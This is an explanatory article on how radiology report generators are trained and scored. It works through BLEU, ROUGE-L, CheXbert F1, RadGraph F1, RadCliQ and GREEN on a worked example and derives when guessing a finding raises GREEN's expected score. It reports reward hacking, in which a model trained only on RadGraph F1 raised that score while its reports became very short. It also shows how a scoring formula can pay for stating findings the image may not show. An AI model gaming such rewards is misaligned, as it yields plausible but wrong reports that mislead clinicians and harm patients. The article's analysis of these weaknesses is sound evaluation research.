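# How metrics and training rewards for radiology reports can favour plausible wording over what the image shows

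## How report generators are trained and scored

Radiology report generators automatically draft reports from medical images, most often chest X-rays and more recently CT scans. Developers evaluate these systems by comparing each draft with a radiologist's report on the same examination, and many now train on that comparison too. The usual scores use only the two texts, so a draft can score well by resembling what radiologists tend to write, even if it doesn't match the patient's image.

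### What a report contains

The two most important sections of a radiology report are the findings, where the radiologist describes the image region by region, and the impression, a short summary with the diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Deep Learning-based Research on Radiology Report Generation* (Liu, Tian and Song, 2023) reproduces a typical report. Its five-sentence findings section describes a heart of normal size, surgical clips in the left mediastinum (the space between the lungs) and no pneumothorax (air outside the lung, which can make it collapse). It also describes a small left pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and an abnormal bulge in the mediastinum that represents adenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes). The impression includes only the effusion and the adenopathy. Generators are usually designed to write the findings section.

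Each clinical statement of this kind is a finding, whether normal ("no pneumothorax") or abnormal ("small left pleural effusion"). Most findings are normal. *Inspecting state of the art performance and NLP metrics* (Pino, Parra and colleagues, 2020) found that about 76% of the sentences in IU X-ray, a small public collection from Indiana, describe no abnormality. The region-by-region format probably accounts for much of this, because a radiologist who examines a film for one reason still comments on the heart, the lungs and the bones, and most of these are normal in most patients. Explicit negatives are also useful to the doctor who ordered the scan, who may mainly want to know that there is no pneumothorax.

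The share varies with the patients. Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024), in *CheXpert Plus*, ran an automatic labeller over the reports of a much larger collection from Stanford. It marked pneumothorax as explicitly absent for 25% of images and present for under 9%, but pleural effusion as absent for 16% and present for 39%. *Recalibration of deep learning models for abnormality detection in smartphone-captured chest radiograph* gives the label "no finding" for 33.3% of the frontal training images from a Boston hospital collection and 8.85% of those from a Stanford one. The 76% comes from one collection and would presumably be lower for sicker patients.

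### The public data

Most of the research rests on a few public collections that pair images with the reports radiologists wrote in routine care.

| Collection | Source | Reports | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston | 227,835 | 377,110 chest X-rays |
| IU X-ray | Indiana Network for Patient Care | 3,955 | 7,470 chest X-rays |
| CheXpert Plus | Stanford Hospital | 187,711 | 223,228 chest X-rays |
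| CT-RATE | Istanbul Medipol University Mega Hospital | 25,692 | 25,692 chest CT scans |

MIMIC-CXR is the standard training set. To build it, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) identified every patient who had a chest X-ray in one hospital's emergency department between 2011 and 2016, then collected all of those patients' chest X-rays from the same years (*MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports*). *Automatic captioning for medical imaging (MIC)*, a literature review, explains that IU X-ray is reported with two sets of counts because its creators gathered 3,996 reports and 8,121 images before settling on the final set. CheXpert Plus is large but awkward for this task because nearly all of its reports have an impression but only 47,328, about a quarter, have a separate findings section.

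CT-RATE extends the same approach to three-dimensional CT scans. In *Generalist foundation models from a multimodal dataset for 3D computed tomography*, Hamamci, Er and colleagues (2024) reconstructed its scans into 50,188 volumes with over 14.3 million slices, or roughly 285 per volume. Each report again has a findings section and an impression. It covers far more image data than an X-ray report does, but is still about a page long.

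Public leaderboards use the same data for testing. *ReXrank* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) ranks chest X-ray report generators on 2,347 studies from MIMIC-CXR, 590 from IU X-ray, 200 from CheXpert Plus and 10,000 private studies from 67 American sites. (A study is one examination, which may include several images.) The paper reports that IU X-ray was the easiest of the four datasets, with high scores across models. ReXrank's eight scores, including BLEU, RadGraph F1 and GREEN, all compare the generated report with the radiologist's.

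### Learning to write like a radiologist

A typical generator has two parts. An image encoder turns the pixels into lists of numbers that represent what is in the picture, and a text decoder writes the report one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the decoder computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the encoded image and the text so far. In the simplest procedure, it then writes the most probable token.

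The first stage of training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to predict the next word of real reports. If r₁, r₂, … are the tokens of the radiologist's report, training minimizes

L = − Σᵢ log p(rᵢ | image, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁).

The loss is small when the model gives high probability to the word the radiologist wrote next. During training, the preceding words come from the radiologist's report, but when the model is in use, they are the words it has already generated.

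This formula gives words that carry a diagnosis the same weight as words that do not. After "there is no pleural", the next word is almost certainly "effusion", and a model can learn this from text alone. The word "no" depends on the patient, but it counts as only one term in the sum. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues, 2025) makes the related criticism that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) optimizes the likelihood of the next word without considering whether the finished report is clinically useful.

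### Learning from a score

A second stage of training addresses this by grading whole reports. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SFT followed by reinforcement learning as the prevailing strategy. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a report, a program gives it a score called the reward, and training makes high-reward reports more likely.

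Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does this by comparing a model's reports with one another. Gundersen and colleagues used it to train RadVLM, a chest X-ray model. The model wrote eight reports for each image, and a program scored each one against the radiologist's report. Training then made reports that scored above the group's average more probable and those that scored below it less probable. The reward was RadCliQ, which combines several simpler text comparisons. Training ran for 300 steps of 512 prompts each, or about 154,000 prompts in all, and included a small penalty for drifting from the starting model.

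Because the drafts are compared with one another, training can reinforce a report that is wrong. If all eight drafts miss a small effusion, the one whose other sentences are closest to the radiologist's wording scores highest, and training makes the model more likely to produce that draft, including its omission.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) works from pairs of reports on the same image, one marked better than the other. In its original form it needs no fresh sampling during training. Write x for the image and the instruction, w for the preferred report, l for the other, π for the model in training and π₀ for a frozen copy of the starting model. DPO computes the margin

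z = β [ log π(w|x)/π₀(w|x) − log π(l|x)/π₀(l|x) ]

and minimizes −log σ(z), where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant that scales the margin. The bracket measures how much more the model has come to favour w over l than it did at the start, and training pushes that difference up.

What the model learns then depends on who or what marked the pair. Radiologists' time is expensive, and Gundersen and colleagues note that two earlier systems, CheXalign and CheXPO, constructed their pairs automatically. When the pairs are marked using a score that compares a draft with the radiologist's report, DPO and GRPO both rely on that kind of score for feedback, and any weakness in it affects both.

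### Text against text

A radiologist looks at the image and writes the reference report. The model receives the same image and generates the candidate report. The score is calculated from these two reports alone, so it measures the candidate against what the radiologist chose to write down, not against the image.

Pino and colleagues give an example from IU X-ray in which the radiologist described an enlarged heart, overexpanded lungs with a flattened diaphragm, and no pneumothorax or effusion. A stock report describing a normal heart, clear lungs and no pneumothorax or effusion scored 0.56 on BLEU and 0.676 on ROUGE-L, two measures of shared wording that run from 0 to 1, even though two of its three sentences were wrong. A fixed report like this, issued for every patient without looking at the image, is called a normal template. *RadMatch* (2026), an evaluation method that matches individual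 findings between reports, includes such templates as a baseline for trained generators.

A score that extracts diseases instead of counting words would catch the enlarged heart, because the reference states it, but would miss any error that the reference shares. Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026) point out in *RadRef* that when the candidate and the reference omit the same finding, comparing the two texts cannot reveal the omission. They also note that in clinical use no reference exists when a draft appears, because the radiologist's report is what the system is drafting. Their score takes the image as input, which is still unusual.

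Findings the reference doesn't mention also cause trouble in the other direction. If a candidate states an effusion and the reference doesn't mention one, the effusion is an unsupported finding. A text comparison can't distinguish an effusion the model invented from a real one the radiologist left out.

### The reference as a stand-in for the image

How often this matters depends on how complete radiologists' reports are. Kobayashi and colleagues compared reports from the Stanford collection with separate readings of the images, counting a finding as present if either of two radiologists saw it. The original reports omitted 14 of 32 cases of cardiomegaly, or enlarged heart (43.8%), 21 of 55 cases of atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung (38.2%), and 16 of 142 effusions (11.3%). The samples are small, and a stricter rule for what counts as present would probably lower these rates, but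 they are not negligible. When these reports are used for scoring, 81 of them record no effusion, but the image showed one in 16 of those studies.

Kobayashi and colleagues attribute omissions in radiology reports mainly to the purpose the reports serve, rather than to carelessness. A radiologist asked to check the position of a tube in an intensive care patient may leave out a mildly enlarged heart that everyone on the ward already knows about. The omission is reasonable in a report written for colleagues but a defect in training data, because a model trained on such reports learns to leave the same things out.

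Chambon and colleagues also measured how far reports differ from images. They automatically extracted labels for 14 diseases from reports and compared them with radiologists' labels using F1, which combines the share of stated diseases that are correct with the share of true diseases recovered and has a maximum of 1. The best labels scored 0.93 against radiologists who had read the reports, but no version exceeded 0.44 against radiologists who had looked only at the images. The gap can't all be attributed to omissions from the reports, because the image test covered only 154 studies, the analysis counted every uncertain mention as a positive, and radiologists disagree with each other about the same film. Still, the result means that a program can extract a report's content accurately and be a poor guide to what the image shows.

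References also contain statements that no model could derive from its input. Johnson and colleagues describe how radiologists in Boston could read the reason for the examination and compare the new scan with the patient's earlier ones. In CheXpert Plus, about 95% of reports have a section listing earlier studies used for comparison. Reports therefore include phrases such as "unchanged effusion". A model that receives one image has no basis for "unchanged", yet SFT trains it to use the word about as often as the training reports do, and the score may then credit it for guessing correctly. *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering*, a review, describes CXR-PRO, a derivative of MIMIC-CXR whose creators deleted mentions of earlier scans because generators so often made them up. Gundersen and colleagues tested RadVLM on references without such mentions.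 This removes one source of noise, but another remains because a report covers every view in the study, while RadVLM receives only a single frontal image.

### When the score becomes the target

If reports with higher scores generally contain fewer errors, a developer can use even an imperfect score to rank models, much as a teacher can rank pupils with an exam that doesn't cover the whole subject. Training a model on the score is a more demanding use. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers rely on them for control. The usual statement of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

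Among reports from ordinary supervised fine-tuned (SFT) models, accurate detection and typical wording may well rise together, so a score that responds to both will look like a measure of accuracy. Reinforcement learning then favours whatever raises that score. Better detection would raise it, but so would safer phrasing, a change of length or a guess at the most common abnormality, and some of these are much easier to learn than finding a faint effusion. Raising the reward without improving what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking. Gundersen and colleagues saw this when they used RadGraph F1, a score based on clinical terms and the relations between them, as the only reward. RadGraph F1 rose, the other scores did not, and the reports became very short.

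They could spot the problem because they also had other scores to check. But a second score computed from the same reference report can't account for findings that the reference omits, and two scores that don't use the images can both improve while the reports match the images less closely.

Two questions matter for each score: how well it tracks factual errors in reports that nobody has optimized for it, and how reports change once a model trains on it. Researchers can test the first by having radiologists count the errors, but a good result there does not guarantee a good result on the second.

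## What each score computes, on one worked example

A single short report is enough to show how the common scores differ. Suppose a radiologist wrote this reference report:

> There is a small left pleural effusion. The heart is normal in size. There is no pneumothorax. There is no focal consolidation.

Consolidation is lung tissue in which fluid or other material has replaced the air. Three candidate reports describe the same image:

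- Candidate A matches the reference except for its first sentence, which is "There is no pleural effusion."
- Candidate B is "Small left pleural effusion. Otherwise normal."
- Candidate C is the reference with "right" in place of "left".

Candidate A misses the patient's only abnormality. Candidate C puts it on the wrong side of the chest, which could matter a great deal if someone later drains the fluid with a needle. Candidate B is terse and leaves out the explicit negatives, but everything in it agrees with the reference, so a sensible score would probably rank B first.

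### BLEU and ROUGE-L

BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many of the candidate's word sequences also occur in the reference. A sequence of n consecutive words is an n-gram, so "pleural effusion" is a 2-gram. For each n, BLEU computes a clipped precision:

pₙ = (candidate n-grams that match the reference, after clipping) / (all n-grams in the candidate)

Clipping counts an n-gram as a match at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. Without it, the candidate "no no no no" would have perfect unigram precision against any reference that contains the word "no".

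Precision alone would also favour very short candidates, since a single safe word can be 100% correct. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty, BP. If the candidate has c words and the reference has r,

BP = 1 when c ≥ r, and BP = e^(1 − r/c) when c < r.

BLEU-N multiplies this penalty by the geometric mean of the precisions for sequences of one to N words:

BLEU-N = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

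Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the reference has 22 words and Candidate A has 20. Of those 20, 19 count as matches. The third "no" doesn't count because the reference contains only two, so p₁ = 19/20 = 0.95. The brevity penalty is e^(1 − 22/20) ≈ 0.905, so BLEU-1 ≈ 0.86. Candidate A loses a little for the extra "no" and for being two words short, but nothing for wrongly reporting that the patient has no effusion.

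Candidate B has six words, five of which match ("otherwise" does not), so its precision is 0.83. Its brevity penalty is e^(1 − 22/6) ≈ 0.07, which lowers its BLEU-1 score to about 0.06. Candidate C matches 21 of 22 words and has no brevity penalty, so it scores 0.95. BLEU-1 therefore ranks B, the only candidate without a false statement, last by a wide margin. BLEU-4, the version most papers on report generation use, also counts longer word sequences and gives the same order, with scores of 0.79 for A, 0.04 for B and 0.87 for C.

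Researchers usually add up matches and lengths over a whole test set before dividing, so the brevity penalty depends on the total length of a model's reports. One terse report like B would lower the score only slightly, but a model that wrote every report in this style would score close to zero.

ROUGE-L comes from the evaluation of summaries. It finds the longest common subsequence (LCS), meaning the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the candidate's length gives a precision, and dividing by the reference's length gives a recall. Their F1 simplifies to

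ROUGE-L F1 = 2 × LCS / (c + r).

The subsequence contains every word of candidate A except the "no" in the first sentence, so the score is 2 × 19 / (20 + 22) ≈ 0.90. Candidate B shares "small left pleural effusion" and a later "normal" with the reference, which gives 2 × 5 / (6 + 22) ≈ 0.36. Candidate C scores 2 × 21 / (22 + 22) ≈ 0.95. Some software gives recall more weight than precision, which shifts these values slightly. ROUGE-L penalises a short report less than BLEU does but ranks the candidates in the same order.

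Both scores give every word the same weight. In this reference, replacing "a" with "one" would lower BLEU-1 and ROUGE-L by the same amount as replacing "left" with "right". *RaTEScore* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) criticizes word-overlap scores for failing to account for negation and synonyms. Ignoring synonyms penalizes correct reports, because "cardiomegaly" and "the heart is enlarged" mean the same thing but have no word in common.

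### BERTScore

BERTScore addresses the synonym problem by comparing vectors instead of words. A language model from the BERT family converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers based on the token and its context. Tokens with related meanings tend to get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

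Write xᵢ for the vectors of the reference's r tokens and yⱼ for those of the candidate's c tokens. Each token is paired with the most similar token in the other report:

Precision = (1/c) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Recall = (1/r) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

BERTScore is the F1 of these two numbers. The values depend on the language model, so they can't be calculated by hand, but we can estimate a lower bound for candidate C's score. Of its 22 words, 21 have an identical match in almost the same context. Even if the similarity between "left" and "right" were zero, the average would fall only to about 21/22, or 0.95. The two words occur in nearly the same contexts, so their vectors are probably close and the actual loss is probably smaller.

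Because BERTScore takes an average, it also doesn't emphasize the key medical terms, a weakness that Zhao and colleagues point out. Changing "an effusion" to "no effusion" affects a few vectors, and the many unchanged words in the rest of the report outweigh them.

### CheXbert F1

CheXbert F1 compares diseases instead of words. It uses the labeller from *CheXbert* (Smit, Jain and colleagues, 2020), a program trained to turn a chest X-ray report into 14 labels. Twelve are abnormalities: atelectasis, cardiomegaly, consolidation, edema, enlarged cardiomediastinum, fracture, lung lesion, lung opacity, pleural effusion, other pleural abnormality, pneumonia and pneumothorax. The other two are support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, and "no finding". The program marks each label except "no finding" as positive, negative, uncertain or blank (not mentioned in the report). "No finding" is either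 positive or blank.

To get from labels to a score, researchers usually reduce each label to positive or not positive, having decided in advance which way uncertain labels should go. A true positive (TP) is a label that is positive in both reports, a false positive (FP) is positive only in the candidate, and a false negative (FN) is positive only in the reference. Then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

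The reference has one positive label, pleural effusion. Candidate A makes that label negative, so it has no true positives and its F1 is 0. Candidates B and C are positive for effusion and nothing else, so each scores 1. CheXbert F1 is therefore sensitive to the error that barely affected BLEU, and it isn't lowered by B's brevity. But C also gets full marks, because none of the 14 labels records a side. A candidate that described a massive effusion would score 1 too, since the labels don't record size either.

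True negatives don't appear in the formula, so candidate A's score doesn't rise when it correctly says that the heart is normal and that there is no pneumothorax or consolidation, and B's score doesn't fall for omitting these statements.

Two common methods combine the labels over a test set. Micro-averaging pools the TP, FP and FN counts of all labels and computes one F1, so common diseases dominate the score. Macro-averaging computes an F1 for each label and takes the mean, so a rare disease counts as much as a common one. Suppose 40 of 100 patients have an effusion and two have a pneumothorax, and a model finds every effusion, misses both pneumothoraces and produces no false positives. On these two labels, its micro F1 is 80/82, or 0.98, but its macro F1 is 0.5.

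Researchers also choose between all 14 labels and a subset of five (atelectasis, cardiomegaly, consolidation, edema and pleural effusion). *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives scores for all four combinations of averaging method and label set for its generator, ARIVE. On the same MIMIC-CXR reports, ARIVE scored 0.652 (micro, five labels), 0.603 (micro, 14), 0.555 (macro, five) and 0.437 (macro, 14). A "CheXbert F1" is therefore hard to interpret without these details.

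The labeller also makes mistakes. Smit and colleagues trained it first on labels from an older, rule-based program and then on 1,000 reports labelled by radiologists. They tested it on 687 MIMIC-CXR reports, using an F1 that also covers negative and uncertain labels. The labeller averaged 0.798, against 0.743 for the rule-based program and 0.805 for a radiologist. Its score varied a lot between labels, from 0.940 for atelectasis and 0.919 for pleural effusion to 0.664 for lung lesion and 0.534 for other pleural abnormality. When a report generator appears to make an error on one of the weaker labels, the error may well be the labeller's.

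Negation often causes errors. The older program labelled "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture" as showing a fracture, because the phrase didn't match its negation rules. A neural network that Smit and colleagues trained only on that program's output labelled the same phrase correctly.

A related score, CheXbert vector similarity, replaces F1 with cosine similarity. Zhang and colleagues, who call it SembScore on their ReXrank leaderboard, describe it as representing each report by a vector of indicators for the 14 labels. If a positive label is 1 and everything else is 0, B and C have the same vector as the reference and score 1. Candidate A shares no positive label with the reference and scores 0. Like F1, this score misses errors in side or size, because it uses the same labels.

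### RadGraph F1

RadGraph F1 keeps more of the report's detail. *RadGraph* (Jain, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) introduced a scheme for turning a report into a graph, a set of terms linked by labelled arrows. Each term, called an entity, is labelled as anatomy or as an observation that is definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent. The arrows, called relations, are of three types. "Located at" links an observation to a body part. "Modify" links a describing word to the term it describes. "Suggestive of" links one observation to another that the radiologist infers from it, as when an opacity suggests an infection.

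A modifier takes the type of the word it modifies, either observation or anatomy. In "right lower lobe", "right" is an anatomy entity that modifies "lobe". The scheme gives the following graphs for the first sentence of the example. Candidate B's phrase "small left pleural effusion" has the same graph as the reference.

| Report | Entities | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| Reference and B | small (present), left (anatomy), pleural (anatomy), effusion (present) | small modifies effusion; left modifies pleural; effusion located at pleural |
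| A | pleural (anatomy), effusion (absent) | effusion located at pleural |
| C | small (present), right (anatomy), pleural (anatomy), effusion (present) | small modifies effusion; right modifies pleural; effusion located at pleural |

Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards*, turned such graphs into a score by computing the F1 between the reference's set and the candidate's set. They defined three versions:

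- The simple version compares entities by their text and type.
- The partial version also requires that the entity has an outgoing arrow in both reports or in neither.
- The complete version also requires that the arrow has the same type and leads to the same term.

Under the simple version, candidate A shares only one item with the reference, "pleural", because "effusion" is marked absent in one report and present in the other. Its F1 is 2 × 1 / (4 + 2) = 0.33. Candidate C shares three of four items and scores 2 × 3 / (4 + 4) = 0.75, and candidate B scores 1. The partial and complete versions give the same values for this sentence.

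The ranking is sensible for this one sentence, but candidate A still gets a third of the marks for the word "pleural", although its meaning contradicts the reference. Such credit is common because anatomy words make up about 44% of the roughly 6.2 million entities that Jain and colleagues extracted automatically from MIMIC-CXR reports, and a candidate can match many of them by mentioning the usual body parts.

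Including the other three sentences changes the result. A plausible annotation adds six entities: "heart" and "size" as anatomy, "normal" as present, and "pneumothorax", "focal" and "consolidation" as absent. The reference then has ten entities. Candidate A has eight, of which seven match, so it scores 14/18, or 0.78. Candidate B has only five, and all of them match, but it scores 10/15, or 0.67. Candidate C has ten, of which nine match, and scores 0.90. A now scores higher than B, even though A misses the only abnormality and B describes it correctly, because A repeats the reference's normal findings term by term.

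One of B's matches is also accidental. Its "normal" refers to everything except the effusion, whereas the reference's "normal" refers to the heart. The simple version counts this as a match, but the partial version doesn't, because only the reference's "normal" has an arrow to a body part. This lowers B's score to 8/15, or 0.53. Candidates A and C keep their scores, so the order stays the same and B falls further behind.

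Published RadGraph F1 scores are not all calculated the same way. Huang and colleagues compute one F1 for entities and another for relations, and report their mean. On the first sentence, candidate C gets 0.75 for entities and 0.67 for relations, or 0.71 overall. Candidate A gets 0.33 and 0, or 0.17 overall, if a relation matches only when both of its terms have the same text and type. On the full report, this method gives A 0.69, B 0.67 and C 0.87, so A still scores slightly higher than B. For training, Huang and colleagues instead used the mean of Delbrouck and colleagues' three versions.

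The choice of version can change the score considerably. Delbrouck and colleagues trained a model by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and scored its MIMIC-CXR reports with all three versions. The simple version gave 23.0%, the partial version 20.2% and the complete version 15.3%. These differences are as large as many of the gaps between published models.

Like CheXbert F1, the score depends on an automatic extractor. Jain and colleagues' best model reached an F1 of 0.94 for entities and 0.82 for relations on reports from Boston, and 0.91 and 0.73 on reports from Stanford. Radiologists also agreed less on the relations in the Stanford reports, where one's annotations scored 0.745 against another's, compared with 0.947 for Boston. Versions of the score that depend heavily on relations are stricter in principle, but extraction errors affect them more.

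The score also depends on the report's length. The 500 training and development reports that radiologists annotated for Jain and colleagues contain about 29 entities each. A candidate that copied a report of that length but changed "left" to "right" would still match 28 of 29 entities and score about 0.97.

RadGraph F1 also has difficulty with synonyms because it matches entities by their text. Zhao and colleagues designed RaTEScore to fix this by comparing vectors for the medical terms, so that "lung" and "pulmonary" count as close. When one report affirms a term and the other denies it, a learned penalty reduces the similarity. Unlike BLEU and RadGraph F1, RaTEScore also uses learned weights that differ by kind of term, on the reasoning that small errors about normal findings matter less than errors about abnormal ones.

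### RadCliQ

RadCliQ combines several of these scores. Its developers fitted a linear regression that predicts, from the component scores, how many errors radiologists would find in a report. In the version that Zhang and colleagues use for ReXrank, it has the form

RadCliQ = w₀ + w₁ × BLEU + w₂ × BERTScore + w₃ × CheXbert similarity + w₄ × RadGraph F1,

where the regression sets the weights w. Because it predicts errors, a lower value is better.

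Papers differ on which components RadCliQ combines. *Radiology-Aware Model-Based Evaluation Metric for Report Generation* (Calamida, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, 2023) describes a regression on only BLEU and RadGraph F1. *GREEN* (Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists ROUGE, BLEU, CheXbert similarity and RadGraph. Zhang and colleagues ran the official software for version 1, so their list is probably the best guide to that version. Anyone comparing RadCliQ values from different papers should check which version each one used.

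RadCliQ also can't be read literally as a number of errors, because it comes from a linear regression, which can give negative values. When Calamida and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate RadCliQ, two of the networks typically gave outputs between −3.5 and +0.5. ReXrank averages RadCliQ over a test set and publishes the reciprocal, so that higher is better. The leading model on MIMIC-CXR had a reciprocal of 0.92, which corresponds to an average RadCliQ of about 1.09.

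RadCliQ values for the three candidates can't be calculated without the weights, but the components allow a partial ranking. Candidate C has a BLEU-2 of 0.93, a CheXbert similarity of 1 and a RadGraph F1 of about 0.90, and its BERTScore must also be high. If the regression rewards higher component scores, C will score very well. None of the four components treats the wrong side as a serious error, so a weighted sum of them can't correct for this.

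Whether A or B ranks higher depends on the weights. Candidate A has a BLEU-2 of 0.83 and a CheXbert similarity of 0, while B has a BLEU-2 of 0.05 and a CheXbert similarity of 1. Calamida and colleagues' results suggest that word overlap could determine the order, at least in the version of RadCliQ they describe. On their own test pairs, the scores from networks that imitated RadCliQ had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.89 with BLEU-2, 0.67 to 0.71 with RadGraph F1 and less than 0.28 with CheXbert similarity. A score with similar correlations would probably favour A.

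### GREEN

GREEN uses a language model as a judge. The judge receives the reference and the candidate, lists the findings on which they agree, and counts the candidate's errors in six categories:

- (a) reporting a finding that the reference does not contain;
- (b) missing a finding that the reference contains;
- (c) giving the wrong location for a finding;
- (d) giving the wrong severity for a finding;
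- (e) mentioning a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference does not make;
- (f) omitting a comparison that describes a change from an earlier scan.

The judge also sorts the errors into clinically significant and insignificant ones. If M is the number of matched findings and E the number of significant errors, then

GREEN = M / (M + E),

and the score is 0 when nothing matches. Insignificant errors appear in the judge's written explanation but not in the formula.

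To build the judge, Ostmeier and colleagues used GPT-4, a commercial model from OpenAI, to analyse 100,000 pairs of reports. Some pairs were random, some contained a real model's output, and others contained deliberate changes, such as shuffled sentences or altered sizes and locations. They then trained a smaller model, with about seven billion parameters, to reproduce GPT-4's analyses. Hospitals can run the smaller model on their own computers without sending patient data elsewhere. It takes about a second per report when processing several at once, compared with roughly 0.015 seconds for ROUGE.

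Candidate A agrees with the reference on the heart, pneumothorax and consolidation and makes one error in category (b), so it scores 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. Candidate C agrees on the same three findings and makes one error in category (c), so it also scores 0.75. GREEN is the only score here with a specific category for C's mistake, but its formula gives every significant error the same weight.

Both values depend on the judge making the obvious choices. If it classed a small effusion as insignificant, candidate A would score 3/3. The judge's instructions contain only the two reports, with no information about the patient's illness or the reason for the scan, so it has little basis for that decision. With candidate C, the judge could count the wrong side as two errors, a missing left effusion and a false right one, giving 3/5. Or it could accept the effusion as a match and deduct only for its location,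 giving 4/5.

Ostmeier and colleagues print a sample judgement that resembles candidate C. Some lung infiltrates are in the "upper middle" right field in the reference but in the "upper dorsal" right field in the candidate. GPT-4 counted one significant location error and three matches, which gives a score of 0.75. Two of the matches are normal statements, one that the costophrenic sinuses (the angles between ribs and diaphragm) are clear and one that there are no other notable findings. The judgement doesn't list another difference, that the infiltrates are "faint" in the reference and "subpleural" in the candidate. The smaller judge may also be weak on location, the only category in which its count of significant errors was further from the radiologists' average than GPT-4's count and every individual radiologist's.

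Candidate B's score can depend heavily on the judge's instructions. The effusion matches, but the candidate doesn't explicitly mention the heart, pneumothorax or consolidation. If the judge counts these as three significant omissions, B scores 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. If it treats them as insignificant, or accepts "otherwise normal" as covering them, B scores 1. The instructions to GPT-4 are inconsistent about omissions. Category (b) covers any finding missing from the candidate, but a note below the list limits evaluation to "only the findings that appear in both reports". Taken literally, that note would rule out categories (a) and (b), so the judge presumably learned some compromise from GPT-4's examples.

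An error also lowers the fraction less in a longer report. If the reference had nine normal findings and candidate A repeated all of them but missed the same effusion, it would score 9/10 instead of 3/4.

### The results side by side

The table below leaves out BERTScore and RadCliQ because computing them requires software. The CheXbert values assume that the labeller labels all three reports correctly, and the RadGraph values use the simple version and the annotation described above.

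| Score | A: effusion missed | B: correct but brief | C: wrong side |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.95 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| CheXbert F1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| GREEN | 0.75 | 0.25 to 1 | 0.75 |

No score reliably ranks B alone in first place. GREEN does so only if its judge is lenient about the unstated normal findings, and CheXbert F1 ties B with C. BLEU, ROUGE-L and RadGraph F1 rank B last. One four-sentence example can't show how often this happens, and real reports usually contain more than one abnormality. But the causes are general. BLEU, ROUGE-L and RadGraph F1 reward repeating normal statements, and CheXbert F1 discards everything except whether a disease is present.

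Comparisons with earlier scans are also difficult to score. RadGraph treats a word such as "increased" as an ordinary observation, so two reports can match on it even though the score doesn't capture what changed or since when. *RadGraph2* (2023) extends the scheme to cover disease progression, but the usual RadGraph F1 uses the original. GREEN has two categories for comparisons, but it too can check only whether the reports agree.

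The last table shows how each score handles five kinds of detail. Size means the extent of a finding, as in "small effusion", and severity means its degree, as in "mild edema".

| Score | Side | Size | Negation | Severity | Comparison with earlier scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, ROUGE-L | One word among many | One word among many | A few words, with no extra weight | One word among many | Credit for shared words such as "unchanged" |
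| BERTScore | Weak, because "left" and "right" probably have similar vectors | Weak | Weak, because unchanged words dominate the average | Weak | Weak |
| CheXbert F1 | Ignored | Ignored | Detected for 13 labels, but correct negatives earn nothing | Ignored | Ignored |
| RadGraph F1 | One entity, plus a relation in some versions | One entity, plus a relation in some versions | Detected through the entity's type | One entity, plus a relation in some versions | Only as ordinary words such as "increased" |
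| RadCliQ | Only through BLEU, BERTScore and RadGraph F1 | Only through BLEU, BERTScore and RadGraph F1 | Through all components | Only through BLEU, BERTScore and RadGraph F1 | Only through BLEU, BERTScore and RadGraph F1 |
| GREEN | Category (c), if the judge calls the error significant | Probably category (d), on the same condition | Category (a) or (b), on the same condition | Category (d), on the same condition | Categories (e) and (f), on the same condition |

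## When a score pays for a finding the image does not show

Candidates A, B and C were fixed reports, but a model in training can change what it writes to raise its score. When an image leaves a finding in doubt, the model can state it, deny it or omit it, and the scoring formula determines which choice has the highest expected score. We can therefore calculate when guessing raises the expected score before anyone trains a model. The calculations below are original except where a source is cited.

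### The guessing threshold in GREEN

Take a draft whose other findings give it m matches and e significant errors, so that its GREEN score so far is g = m/(m + e). The model is unsure about one more abnormality, such as a small effusion, which the reference contains with probability p. An invented effusion and a missed one each count as one error. The draft then ends up with one of four scores:

| | Reference contains the effusion | Reference does not |
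|---|---|---|
| Draft states it | (m + 1)/(m + e + 1) | m/(m + e + 1) |
| Draft omits it | m/(m + e + 1) | m/(m + e) |

If the reference contains the effusion, stating it raises the score by 1/(m + e + 1). If not, stating it lowers the score by m/(m + e) − m/(m + e + 1), which simplifies to g/(m + e + 1). A false claim therefore costs only g times as much as a true claim earns. Stating the effusion raises the expected score when p > (1 − p)g, or

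p > g/(1 + g).

Stating a finding raises the expected score when its probability p is above a threshold, which is 0.23 if the rest of the report scores g = 0.3 and 0.44 if it scores g = 0.8. The threshold never exceeds one half, because g can't exceed 1. If the rest of the report has three matches and seven errors, and the probability of an effusion is p = 0.3, stating the effusion gives an expected score of 0.300 and omitting it gives 0.292, although the claim is wrong seven times out of ten. With eight matches and two errors, the same claim lowers the expected score from 0.778 to 0.755.

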